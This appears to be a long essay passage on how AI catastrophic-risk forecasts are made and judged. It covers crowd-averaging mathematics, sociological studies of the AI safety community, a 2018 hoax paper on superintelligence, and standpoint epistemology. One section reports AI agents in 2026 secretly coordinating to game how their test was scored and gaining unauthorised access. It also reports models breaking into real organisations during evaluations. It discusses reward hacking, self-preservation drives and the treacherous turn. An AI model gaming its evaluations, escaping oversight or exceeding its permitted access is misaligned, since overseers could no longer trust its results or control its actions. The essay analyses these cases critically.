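Separating these explanations would require assigning people to social positions at random, which nobody can do. Researchers could at least record more about the people they ask. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a recent attempt at a wider panel. Its organisers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and answer again, and they sought variety in region, type of expertise and employer. IDM reports that the 272 participants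 came from 37 countries. However, participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The panel is geographically wider than the tournament but equally closed to the people whose lives Harding would start from, such as benefits claimants in Rotterdam.

### Why a mixed crowd can do better

The usual mathematical case for including different kinds of people rests on two results. Scott Page, whose work with Lu Hong appears in Cremer and Kemp's argument, calls one of them the diversity prediction theorem. It concerns people who each guess a number, so it fits forecasting better than the problem-solving model does. If a crowd's guess is the average of its members' guesses, then

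crowd's squared error = average squared error of the members − variance of their guesses

where the variance is the average squared distance between each guess and the crowd's average.

Suppose the truth is 5 and two people guess 1 and 13. Their errors are 4 and 8, so their average squared error is (16 + 64) / 2 = 40. The crowd's guess is their average, 7, and each person is 6 away from it, so the variance is 36. Subtracting the variance from the average squared error gives 40 − 36 = 4, which matches the crowd's squared error, since 7 is 2 away from 5. The crowd did better because one person guessed too low and the other too high, so most of their errors cancelled out.

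The result holds for any set of guesses, because the difference between each person's guess and the truth is the difference between their guess and the crowd's plus the difference between the crowd's guess and the truth, and differences from an average always sum to zero. The result also means that disagreement helps only if it reduces individual accuracy very little. If a third person guesses 40, the variance rises from 36 to about 266, but the average squared error rises to 435, and the crowd's guess becomes 18, which is 13 away from the truth instead of 2.

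Individual errors also can't cancel out when a crowd forecasts a single event and is judged by the outcome. A catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so the truth is 0 or 100 per cent, and every error is in the same direction. If two people say 1 per cent and 13 per cent and no catastrophe happens, their average of 7 per cent is as far from the truth as their forecasts are on average, and the person who said 1 per cent did better than the crowd. Errors can cancel only if "the truth" means the probability that all the evidence would support, and nobody can check a forecast against that.

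The other result puts figures on the point that averaging cannot remove an error everyone shares. The larger the shared part of people's errors, the higher the correlation between the errors of any two of them. If each of *n* forecasters has a typical error of σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With an individual error of 10, the formula gives the following.

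| Forecasters | Error if the correlation is 0.6 | Error if the correlation is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 7.7 | 3.2 |

Ten forecasters whose errors are mostly their own do much better than any number of forecasters who think alike.

The formula also shows why it can help to include less accurate forecasters. Suppose one forecaster has a typical error of 10 and a newcomer has a typical error of 15. If their errors are unrelated, the average of their two estimates has a typical error of about 9, which is better than either forecaster alone. If the correlation between their errors is 0.25, the average does no better than the better forecaster, and at higher correlations it does worse. This is probably the strongest purely epistemic argument for the participation conclusion, since it requires only that newcomers make sufficiently different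 errors, not that they have any special insight into AI.

Whether people from different social positions make different errors is a factual question, and they may not. In 2022 the superforecasters and the AI experts came from different professions and reasoned differently, but both underestimated AI progress. An equal-weight average of their forecasts would have given the actual results a lower probability than the experts' forecasts did.

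Kauk's study shows that forecasts can agree without being independent. Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The standard deviation of the human researchers' answers was five times as large. Kauk thinks the models largely echo what people have written, and 18 per cent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Their median matches the latest AI Impacts figure, so a minister who consulted both might be counting the same researchers' views twice.

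The method of pooling matters as well. The simple average of Bengio's 20 per cent and LeCun's 0.01 per cent is 10 per cent. Many forecasters prefer to average the odds, multiplying the two odds and taking the square root, because a simple average gives the highest estimates so much influence. That method gives about 0.5 per cent. If a precaution is worth taking only when the risk is above 1 per cent, a government would take it based on the simple average but not on the average of the odds. Including more people doesn't settle which method to use, and neither do the two results above, which assume a simple average.

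### A forecast nobody can score in time

The tournament's forecasts for 2100 cannot be checked in time to inform current decisions about AI, and if humans go extinct by then, no one will be left to check them.

Even the outcome in 2100 might do little to show which group's forecast was better. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62 per cent chance of avoiding extinction from AI by then, and the experts gave it 97 per cent. Survival would therefore favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of about 1.03, which is almost no evidence. Some 86 planets like ours would all have to survive the century before the evidence favoured the superforecasters' figure by ten to one. Extinction would favour the experts by about eight to one.

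So the people with the best claim to judge the forecasters have to rely on substitutes. They can measure accuracy on questions about the next few years, as the institute has done, and hope that it carries over to the long-run question. They can also break that question into parts and score the parts that have answers. Some parts concern institutions, such as whether a regulator will act within a year of the first reports that a system is failing, or whether a company will withdraw a product after its own staff complain. An organiser could recruit people who have fought such institutions over automated decisions, pay them for accuracy like everyone else, and compare their scores with those of the superforecasters and AI experts. The result would show whether they have the epistemic advantage that standpoint theorists claim for them, on the part of the problem where it is most plausible.

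## A study of how the AI safety community produces its forecasts

The 2022 tournament left open whether effective altruism makes people worry about AI or attracts people who already do. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of technology, and four co-authors argue in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community", with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. If people in that community would have come to fear AI whether or not it was dangerous, their agreement gives an outsider very little evidence that it is dangerous.

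### How the study was made

Ahmed said in a published conversation, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), that she had noticed the community as a graduate student at Berkeley, where its members stuck together at AI events. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to its causes through the FTX Future Fund, and she wanted to see what a small, well-connected group would do with sudden wealth. She remembers asking her co-authors why the study would matter if the community had dissolved a year later. FTX went bankrupt that November, but the community kept growing.

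The study uses the idea of an epistemic culture, which the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina developed by comparing how particle physicists and molecular biologists establish facts. It examines four "sites" where the AI safety community works: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research papers, and prize competitions. Because it aims to describe this community in detail, it does not examine parallel communities in depth, such as the researchers who study the present-day harms of AI.

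The study doesn't compare AI safety with a second community, so a reader can't tell which of the practices it describes are peculiar to AI safety and which any young field would develop. Molecular biologists, for example, also have career advice, prizes and colleagues who read each other's papers.

### Forecasts, prizes and grants

To show how the sites connect, Ahmed and colleagues describe an imaginary computer science student. She joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and decides to work on risks from AI. She takes a job at a company that builds language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers from the same forums. Eventually she notices that the community that influenced her biggest decisions is also influencing companies, universities and governments.

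A forecast can persuade a student that AI safety is urgent, and a few years later her research can inform someone else's forecast. Ahmed makes a similar point in a podcast episode, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*. She describes a community that keeps reproducing its own sense of urgency, much of which comes from American fear that China will build advanced AI first.

Forecasting also spreads concepts. Anyone who answers the question "When will artificial general intelligence arrive?" accepts that it is one thing and that it will arrive on a date, even if their answer is 2300. Harding wants inquirers to examine shared assumptions like these.

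Prize competitions could serve to recruit people or to find mistakes. In 2022 Nick Beckstead of the FTX Future Fund announced prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that would inform either the fund's basic assumptions about AI or a panel of superforecasters. After FTX went bankrupt, he wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay. Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023, and Schukraft (2023) reports 135 submissions. Most of the six winning essays argued for less danger or slower progress than the foundation expected, and one was titled *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. The foundation gave another $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its account of a tournament in which superforecasters put the risk of extinction far below the experts' figure.

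Paying for that suggests the funder wanted more than to hear its own beliefs repeated. But the funder chose the question, and people who think the question is a mistake had little reason to enter.

Ahmed's remarks about money are more worrying. She told Hendrix that some computer science professors used Future Fund grants to buy themselves out of teaching for a term, and treated the money like any other grant without asking about the project behind it. She also said she and her colleagues had seen people on the forums advise one another not to mention a connection with effective altruism. Medical researchers have to disclose who pays them so that readers can discount their results accordingly. Readers need the same information about AI forecasters to work out how many independent opinions they are hearing.

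Hendrix mentioned that Senator Chuck Schumer, at one of his forums on AI, tried to get everyone in the room to give their p(doom). The question had started as a half-joke among rationalists and was now being used to brief the US Senate.

The philosopher Émile Torres, who spent ten years in the movement and is now among its harshest critics, claimed in the same conversation that its vision of the future came almost entirely from white men at elite universities and in Silicon Valley. Torres added that its books contain virtually nothing about how indigenous people, Muslims, feminists or disabled people might imagine the future. A standpoint theorist would care more about this than about the grants. But Torres gave no figures for the community's membership, and Ahmed and colleagues focus on its practices.

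Ahmed has since interviewed people who work on the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to act on human values. Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025) advertised a talk on her preliminary findings. The talk's title refers to an "epistemic monoculture", but the notice does not include any findings that would let outsiders assess that description.

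Another set of interviews suggests a more divided field. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, and asked them to give their own views rather than defer to others. They disagreed more than the interviewer had expected. Seventeen people are too few to settle the matter, and they could disagree about how AI will go wrong while all believing that it probably will.

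### What the journal articles leave out

Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety community, while Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, studied academic journal articles on the community's subject. They searched two large indexes in September 2024 and found 233 entries. After removing duplicates and off-topic articles, they had 81 peer-reviewed papers, and at least two of them read each one.

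Bareis and colleagues found that many of the papers they studied calculate probabilities or dates. One puts the chance of human-level AI within the next few years at 5 per cent. Another speculates that building AI agents out of language models could cut the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05 per cent. Bareis and colleagues call such figures "technologies of distance", the historian Theodore Porter's phrase for numbers that let strangers trust a result without knowing who produced it. This is close to Haraway's god trick, but it is their interpretation, and they did not test how readers respond. The 0.05 per cent figure also shows that such numbers can be used to reassure people as well as to alarm them.

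The study's most interesting finding is that almost none of the 81 papers discuss the things AI development depends on, such as chips, investment, data centres or politics. Most treat AI as a free-standing agent whose abilities simply grow. One exception is by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that shrinking transistors gets harder and research gets less productive, so growth in AI capabilities should run into limits.

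The finding probably doesn't apply to the forecasts people usually quote. Bareis and colleagues deliberately excluded blogs, books and commentaries, although they note that these dominate the debate, and some of the best-known forecasts appeared in such sources. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy started from the price of computing, the money companies would spend on it and improvements in algorithms. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, is largely about data centres, chips and rivalry between the United States and China. To show that these forecasters ignore material conditions, a critic would have to examine both texts.

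### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

People commit the genetic fallacy when they judge a claim true or false by how someone came to believe it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. Dreams are an unreliable guide to chemistry, but that didn't matter here because other chemists could check the structure against the way benzene behaves.

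Anyone who argues that AI can't be dangerous because a billionaire paid people to worry about it commits the genetic fallacy. Ahmed and colleagues make only the much more defensible claim that understanding the AI safety community's culture is crucial to evaluating what its members claim to know.

The origin of a belief matters more when nobody can check the belief directly. A person who says the chance of extinction is 10 per cent is partly asking others to trust their judgement, so it is reasonable to ask how they acquired it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, like most philosophers trained at Oxford, accepted the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths. He realised that if he had gone to Harvard, where many rejected it, he would probably have rejected it too. That bothered him, because students at both places could read the same arguments.

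Still, Cohen's example doesn't show that Oxford was wrong. One university may simply have taught the subject better. The stronger argument against a belief is that its holders would have it whether or not it were true. In terms of the likelihood ratio, this means

P(they believe it | it is true) / P(they believe it | it is false) = 1

so learning that they believe it should leave everyone else's probability where it was.

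The way people join a community can have this effect even if all its members reason well. Suppose careful study of the arguments about AI would convince 30 per cent of people if the danger is real and 10 per cent if it isn't, since good-sounding arguments sometimes mislead. An investigator who explains the arguments to ten people chosen at random and convinces three has found some evidence of danger, with a likelihood ratio of about 4.6. If she instead questions ten people who work on AI safety, she will find ten worried people whether or not the danger is real, because the people whom the arguments failed to convince have taken other jobs. The likelihood ratio is then 1.

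To make this argument against the real community, a critic would need to know how many people studied the arguments and walked away, and neither study includes that number. Ahmed did tell Hendrix that she still meets people wearing effective altruist clothing who say they don't agree with all the ideas but like the community. That counts slightly against the critic, because it suggests that people can belong to the community without accepting all of its ideas.

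It would also help to see whether the beliefs changed when the rewards did. The collapse of FTX was a natural experiment. The Future Fund's grants stopped, and Ahmed and colleagues report that the community was still thriving, so that money can't have been the only thing sustaining the belief. But Open Philanthropy was still making grants, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, which gave people a new reason to take the subject seriously.

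A critic might also look for signs that nothing could change these people's minds. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces interviews with Hinton, Bengio, Kokotajlo and others about why they were still worried, for a set of articles on correcting AI hype. Their persistence could mean that they ignore evidence against their view or that the evidence wasn't very strong. A 2023 project that brought worried experts and sceptics together offers a better test. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that for at least half the people on each side there was a question, answerable by 2030, that was at least 5 to 10 per cent as informative as being told outright whether AI had caused a catastrophe. That is a small amount of information, but it counts against the claim that nothing could change their minds.

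These studies make it plausible that the community's agreement is weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of its members, but they do not show that it is no evidence at all.

### Judging the arguments instead

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* gives the community's own answer. If an engineer explains exactly why a bridge will fall, and the listener can follow every step, the engineer's reputation stops mattering, and the engineer's employer and friends should stop mattering too.

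The soundness of an argument does not depend on who proposes it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reconstructs three of the sceptics' arguments and evaluates each one. The distraction argument, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, is about priorities, so it could be sound even if the risk of extinction were 10 per cent. The checkpoints argument, that people will have chances to intervene along the way, bears directly on the probability of extinction.

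A p(doom) depends on its author's judgement as well as their arguments. Anyone can assess Ord's comparison with blackbirds and orangutans without considering his history, but his history is relevant to his 20 per cent figure, which rests partly on his judgement. Forecasters' histories may also affect which arguments exist, since a community that pays people to imagine machines escaping control will develop more arguments about that than about anything else.

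### The critics' own position

Bareis and colleagues did their review as part of a project funded by Germany's Federal Ministry of Education and Research, according to ITAS's *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*. Their field, technology assessment, advises governments on how new technologies will affect society, and they concluded that the debate needs more attention to society. One would expect such a conclusion from people with that training, just as one would expect engineers to write about functions and benchmarks.

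Their distance from Silicon Valley may also have led them to mistake everyone there who talks about superintelligence for members of one camp. They write that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen helped move the existential-risk agenda into the centre of American policy, but in 2023 he published a manifesto that listed "existential risk" among the ideas he regarded as enemies.

Ahmed's study appeared in a special issue about power. Its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that other venues had been reluctant to publish work of this kind. Burrell said the contributors reviewed one another's papers. This was a sensible response to reviewers who disliked criticism, but it is also how an inward-looking community works. The AI safety community could give much the same reason for building its own forums.

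Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the charge from a friendlier position, suggesting that these researchers may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks. A reader replied in the comments that most scholars in MATS, an AI safety training programme, publish at a main conference, and that the *AI 2027* team had worked closely with prominent critics of their outlook. Someone should check these claims by counting the publications and collaborations.

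None of this refutes the critics, but it does mean that they can't dismiss the forecasters for their social origins without accepting the same treatment. Haraway would say that the critics also see from a particular position and need to tell readers what it is.

### The community's predictions

Many people trust this community because it took AI seriously long before most experts did. If its members have often been right, their beliefs must depend on more than one another's opinions. Some predictions with dates follow.

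| Made in | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Yudkowsky's institute would itself build an AI that surpasses humans, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Wrong |
| 2020 | Cotra: even odds of AI that transforms the economy by 2050, which she moved to 2040 in 2022 | Still open |
| 2021 | Kokotajlo: sweeping limits on exports of AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million | Right |
| 2021 | Kokotajlo: AI matches expert players of the board game Diplomacy in 2025 | Too late, since Meta's system was among the top tenth of online players in 2022 |
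| 2022 | Yudkowsky: at least a 16% chance that AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (Christiano said 8%) | AI reached the gold standard in 2025 |

Yudkowsky's early prediction was much too fast, and he has since abandoned many of the views behind it. Most of the later errors were predictions that were too slow, and even Yudkowsky thought AI was more likely to fail than succeed on the Olympiad. The list is also biased in the community's favor, because people remember Kokotajlo's 2021 essay largely for how accurate it was. A proper test would score every prediction that members made in a given year. Cotra has done well on something like this as an individual. According to Robert Wiblin's introduction of her on his podcast, she had recently placed third out of 413 people at forecasting AI developments.

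Two prominent forecasts can soon be checked. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel prizewinners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027, and in *AI 2027*, AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027. Critics who want to test such claims should state them accurately. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, reads both *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book as asserting that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. But *AI 2027* has an alternative ending in which people slow down and keep control, while the book's prediction depends on somebody building superintelligent AI and gives no date.

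The agent incidents of 2026 are a better test of the community's ideas about danger. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents behind the July attack on Hugging Face had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that they seemed mainly to be working out how their test was scored.

Safety researchers had predicted part of this. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues described systems that get a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, made an early case for instrumental convergence. He expected systems to seek resources and try to stay switched on. The agents did gain access they weren't supposed to have, though METR's account gives no sign that they were after resources or survival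 for their own sake.

Other details fit the predictions less well. In 2002 Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to talk volunteers into letting it out, because he expected persuasion to be the weak point. In July 2026, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations that people had set up incorrectly, so the models did not need to persuade anyone. The sociologist Charles Perrow described accidents of this kind in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book about nuclear plants and other complicated systems in which small mistakes combine. Bareis and colleagues complain that the literature lacks this kind of knowledge.

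The attack also did not look like Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak and strikes only when nobody can stop it. These agents misbehaved while people could still stop them. A believer can reply, perhaps correctly, that only weaker systems get caught. But someone who counts bad behaviour as a sign of danger and good behaviour as a sign of better-hidden danger holds a belief that no behaviour could weaken. A worried forecaster can avoid this by saying in advance how much a few years without serious incidents would lower their estimate of the risk.

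The community's success with capability forecasts has another explanation besides good judgement. Its members work at the companies that build these systems, and Torres argues that the movement inspired the founding of several of those companies. If a forecaster predicts fast progress and then helps bring it about, the forecast succeeds through influence as well as foresight.

Even perfect foresight about AI capabilities would leave most of the question of catastrophic risk unresolved. If rapid progress made it certain that people will build something more intelligent than humanity, Ord's estimate for AI would double from 10 to 20 per cent, but that certainty could raise it no further. A sceptic who shared his even odds on that step but put the chance of then losing control at 1 in 400 would raise the estimate from 0.125 to 0.25 per cent. Their estimates would still differ by a factor of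 80, even though both had been equally right about progress.

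## A hoax paper on feminist epistemology and superintelligence

Ahmed and her colleagues studied how people come to worry about AI, but did not conclude that the worry is mistaken. In 2018 three opponents of this kind of scholarship wrote a hoax paper with a cruder argument, roughly that white men fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, because they are white men. A feminist journal sent back an encouraging reply. Philosophers have long accused standpoint theory itself of some of the paper's faults.

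### The argument of an invented author

Boghossian, Lindsay and Pluckrose wrote *Super-Frankenstein and the Masculine Imaginary* under the name Stephanie Moore, an invented scholar with a doctorate but no university post. Boghossian taught philosophy at Portland State University, Lindsay had a doctorate in mathematics, and Pluckrose edited the magazine Areo. They wrote 20 hoax papers in ten months for journals in gender studies and related fields.

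Moore starts from the "masculine imaginary", the philosopher Luce Irigaray's term for a way of picturing the world that Moore describes as rigid, linear and destructive. AI systems learn from human culture, so Moore expects them to absorb this outlook along with society's prejudices. She has evidence for part of this, a 2017 study in *Science* which found that standard machine learning picks up stereotypes from ordinary text. She then turns to the control problem, which is how to ensure that an AI more capable than people does them good. She claims that because researchers think of the task as control, any system they build will learn to dominate. In her view, white men sense this and fear being treated as they have treated everyone else, and their fears are "white patriarchal society seeing itself".

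Moore draws her remedy from *Frankenstein*. Following the sociologist Bruno Latour, she reads the novel as the story of a creature that turned vicious because its maker abandoned it, and she asks AI researchers for empathy and "more fluidity".

Moore's main target is a chapter by Émile Torres, who then favoured a "friendly supersingleton", a world government run by a benevolent superintelligence. She asks whose idea of benevolence it would enforce. That is a sensible question, close to the one Cremer and Kemp put to Ord about who "we" are.

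Moore treats the danger as real. She calls solving the control problem necessary but not sufficient, and suggests that a system built by such people might do exactly what AI safety researchers fear. So her explanation of why the researchers are afraid is separate from her view of whether they are right.

The three hoaxers summarized the paper as demanding that developers program AI with "irrationalist knowledges" and give it control over humanity. The first part is roughly fair, but in the text they posted, Moore never calls for AI to control humanity and writes that a superintelligent instrument of control is not what we need. The posted references have an access date of 17 July 2018, the date of the journal's decision, so this text may be a revision, and an earlier draft may have fitted the summary better.

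In *A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair* (2023), Cole found similar mismatches in the project's best-known papers. For example, the hoaxers told interviewers that one paper recommended training men like dogs with electric collars, but its text calls the dog training "purely metaphorical". Cole suspects that they misremembered their own work under pressure to publish, and does not accuse them of lying.

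### What the journal's letter can show

The hoaxers published the letter that the journal, *Feminist Theory*, sent to Moore. In it, an administrative assistant invited her to revise the article and wrote that two experts had found it "a strong piece." The only comment attached was "Please reduce word length and bring in line with journal requirements."

The paper got no further. That summer, journalists discovered that another hoax paper, about dog parks, had a fictitious author, and the three went public in October. Their account of the project, *Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship* (Areo, 2018), lists seven papers as accepted, four of them published, and six as abandoned. Moore's was among the seven still in progress. Cole's re-evaluation covers only the prominent papers and omits this one, so the evidence for its reception is the letter the hoaxers posted.

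If the letter is complete, no reviewer asked Moore for evidence of her claim that white men are creating AI because they are losing confidence in their ability to control women and other groups. She offers none, and a careful reviewer would have asked for some. Spruce, Breslow and Ojeda (2018), three gender scholars at the London School of Economics, replied that the hoaxers had misunderstood "the generosity of peer reviewers". Generosity is a good reason to be polite about an unknown scholar's weak paper, but it doesn't explain why nobody asked for evidence.

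One letter can't show how often this happens. The same journal had also considered another of the trio's papers, and a reviewer who was "extremely sympathetic" to its politics still advised against publishing it as it stood.

The whole project has a similar weakness. The hoaxers admit that it was not "particularly controlled". Yet, as Musa al-Gharbi's *Sokal Squared Grievance Studies Hoax* (2018) describes, they presented their publications as proof that groupthink and confirmation bias define research on race, gender and sexuality. To learn whether gender studies is unusually easy to fool, they would have had to send comparable bogus papers to journals in other fields. If economics journals would also have accepted seven out of 20, the seven acceptances don't show a problem particular to gender studies.

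They could also have tested for political bias by sending reviewers two versions of one paper with opposite conclusions. Michael Mahoney ran a similar test in 1977. He gave 75 reviewers for a psychology journal manuscripts that described the same procedure but reported different results, and they judged the work more harshly when the results contradicted the theory they favoured. So reviewers in other fields are also more lenient towards conclusions they like.

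The hoaxers first asked whether good journals would publish obvious nonsense, and within a few months they concluded that they would not. They then studied the literature, followed reviewers' advice and did much better. Lagerspetz, in *The Grievance Studies Affair Project* (2020), concludes that they had learned to write acceptable articles, and that the line between a hoax and a serious paper had gradually blurred. Moore's paper is a good example. It reports no invented data, and the hoaxers say that all their citations are real. Apart from the false name, it is a hoax only because the hoaxers didn't believe it, which has no bearing on whether the argument is good.

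### Where Moore departs from standpoint theory

In their essay, the hoaxers describe standpoint theory as the view that women and minorities have special ways of knowing that privileged people cannot reach, and say it leads to relativism. Harding and Haraway reject this picture. Harding holds that anyone can start inquiry from marginal lives, and Haraway calls relativism a "god trick". The hoaxers apparently wrote a comment under the gender scholars' reply (LSE, 2018), stating that their target was one form of feminist epistemology and not feminist criticism as such.

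Moore's reference list includes Haraway's earlier essay on cyborgs and a chapter by Collins, but not *Situated Knowledges* or anything by Harding, Hartsock or Smith. Her argument departs from all three of standpoint theory's main claims: that knowledge is situated, that a standpoint is an achievement and that some standpoints have an epistemic advantage.

A standpoint theorist could agree that researchers' lives affect which dangers they imagine, but would want evidence about how. Moore attributes one way of imagining AI to white men in general. She lists the psychologist Steven Pinker among thinkers worried about AI, one paragraph after quoting him mocking that worry.

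She also writes that domination is familiar to all women and people of colour, as though nobody had to work out what the experience means. She never mentions anything about AI that people in marginal positions know and the researchers don't. She could have asked people whom an automated system had misjudged, but she relies on literary theory.

The paper also lacks strong objectivity. Moore repeats the claim that superintelligence may well arrive this century and cites the 2016 survey of AI researchers in support. Harding would have started by examining that survey, in which the dates researchers gave for human-level machines depended heavily on the continent where they had studied.

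In this story, it is Pinker who infers from the researchers' identity that their fears are false. In the passage that Moore quotes, he says that people who predict an AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". On its own, that would be the genetic fallacy. But he also argues separately that being clever is different from wanting power. That argument deserves an answer, and the answer would be the same if the worriers were all women. According to Cole, Pinker was also one of the hoax's prominent supporters.

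### Essentialism

Moore assumes that white men share an outlook because they are white men. Philosophers call this essentialism, and critics have accused standpoint theory of it since the 1980s, particularly because Hartsock based a feminist standpoint on the work women do as mothers. Elizabeth Spelman argued in *Inessential Woman* (1988) that feminists who wrote about "women" in general were often describing white, middle-class women.

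Standpoint theorists mostly accepted this point. Collins wrote about Black women in particular, and Haraway denied that there could be a single feminist standpoint. In 1994 the political philosopher Iris Marion Young offered a more general reply, using an example from Jean-Paul Sartre. People waiting at a bus stop may have nothing in common except depending on the same bus. If it is always late, they all have the same reason to complain, and they may organise. So the members of a group can share a position, and learn something from it, even if they have no common nature.

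This reply works, but a critic then has to choose a group that suits the question. Women are probably too broad a group to have a distinctive view of AI catastrophe. People who have appealed against a decision made by a computer are a narrower group, and they have dealt with the same kind of institution.

The same applies to forecasters. Moore presents Torres as a typical voice of the masculine imaginary, but Torres later left the movement and became one of its harshest critics, which nobody could have predicted from Torres's race and sex.

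### Automatic privilege

Another common objection is that standpoint theory gives people authority just for being oppressed. Wylie and most of her colleagues reject this, since they think people have to work to achieve a standpoint. The philosopher Uma Narayan warned in 1989 against romanticising the position of people who live between two cultures. Some gain a critical view of both, but others feel at home in neither, or keep the two halves of their lives apart.

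A critic can further object that social position doesn't seem to matter if some oppressed people lack the standpoint and some privileged people can acquire it.

A person's position can still make them more likely to know something, even though it neither guarantees the knowledge nor rules it out. Suppose that 30 per cent of people who have fought a welfare agency over an automated decision understand how such agencies hide mistakes, compared with 3 per cent of everyone else. Finding ten people who understand this would take, on average, about 33 interviews with such claimants or about 333 with members of the general public. In *Elon Musk, Standpoint Epistemologist*, even Singal (2026), who thinks the way people use standpoint theory in online arguments is "irredeemably dumb", finds a claim of this kind "pretty obviously defensible".

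The numbers in that example are invented, and the claim is only as strong as the evidence for the real numbers. With the invented numbers, relying on a single invited claimant would fail seven times out of ten.

### The bias paradox

If every view is partial, it seems unfair to criticise forecasters for being partial, and there is no obvious reason to prefer anyone else's view to theirs. The feminist philosopher Louise Antony called this the bias paradox in 1993. It is especially a problem for standpoint theorists because they say both that all knowledge is situated and that some situations produce better knowledge than others.

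Antony's solution is to stop treating bias as bad in itself. She thought children learn to talk quickly partly because they are born with a bias towards certain kinds of grammar, and that a child with no expectations would never manage it. A good bias leads people towards the truth, and we find out which biases do that by checking.

Antony's answer works well where we can check which biases lead to the truth. The superforecasters' habit of starting from past frequencies is a bias with an excellent record, although it misled them about the Mathematical Olympiad. But nobody can check this for human extinction, so Antony's answer doesn't help us judge estimates of p(doom).

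Kristina Rolin proposed a different solution in 2006. She argued that we can justify a claim without first finding a neutral standpoint. In any discussion, people take some things for granted until somebody gives a specific reason to doubt them. For example, Ord halves his estimate of the total risk because he expects societies to respond to warnings. Someone who has watched an agency ignore warnings for years can challenge that step with examples, Ord can cite the asteroid programme in reply, and both may learn something.

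Rolin's reply seems right to me, and it shows why more people should be able to challenge an estimate. But a critic might also want to rank the challengers' estimates above the forecasters', and the reply provides no way to do that.

### Deferring to whoever is in the room

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, whom Singal names among the critics of this kind of deference, made the best-known version of the argument in his essay *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020). He accepts that knowledge is situated and that marginalised people have advantages in gaining some of it. But he objects to putting this into practice by habitually deferring to whichever member of a marginalised group happens to be present.

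The people worst affected by an injustice are often in prison, out of work or without internet access, so they rarely reach the rooms where others make decisions. Those who do get in have usually passed through universities and professions that kept the rest out. The traits that got them in also make them unlike the people they are supposed to speak for.

Suppose a system has wronged 10,000 people, and 200 of them have the education, contacts and free time to be 50 times as likely as the others to be invited. Their combined weight is 10,000 (200 × 50), against 9,800 for everyone else, so an invited guest is slightly more likely than not to come from the best-connected 2 per cent.

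Deference also lets powerful people listen respectfully and change nothing else. Táíwò would rather they helped to build something. He points to Flint, Michigan, where officials insisted that the tap water was safe. Residents worked with scientists to test it and found dangerous levels of lead. They knew from experience that something was wrong, and the tests gave them evidence that officials could not dismiss.

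Standpoint theorists can accept nearly all of this. Deferring to one person skips the collective reflection that they say produces a standpoint, and as Tilton argued, it excuses everyone else from learning. A busy official sometimes has no time to learn and must trust somebody, but the official then needs a reason to trust that person on that subject, as with any other expert.

Táíwò's argument applies equally to the forecasters. When Senator Schumer tried to get a p(doom) from everyone at his forum, he too was collecting the opinions of whoever had been able to get into the room.

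### Elon Musk on people without children

In February 2026, after the Wall Street Journal profiled Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on the character of Anthropic's AI model Claude, Elon Musk responded, "Those without children lack a stake in the future." Askell answered that she intended to have children but felt she already had a strong stake, because she cared about people thriving whether or not they were related to her. Musk replied, "You cannot understand my point until you have a child", and compared her to someone who has never been in love.

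Singal calls this standpoint epistemology, and Musk's argument resembles it in form, though Musk has no connection with feminist theory. According to dev.ua's *Those who don't have children lack interest in the future*, he has 14 children and thinks Askell is unsuited to her job.

His two remarks make different claims. The first is that childless people have less reason to care what happens. Askell's reply addresses this, since people care about many things besides their descendants. Having a stake can also bias people's judgment even as it makes them care more, which is why courts remove judges who have a stake in a case.

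The second remark is about knowledge, and a version of it is defensible. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot know what having a child will be like for them until they have one. But knowing what it is like to love one's child is very different from knowing how an AI system should behave or how likely it is to cause a disaster.

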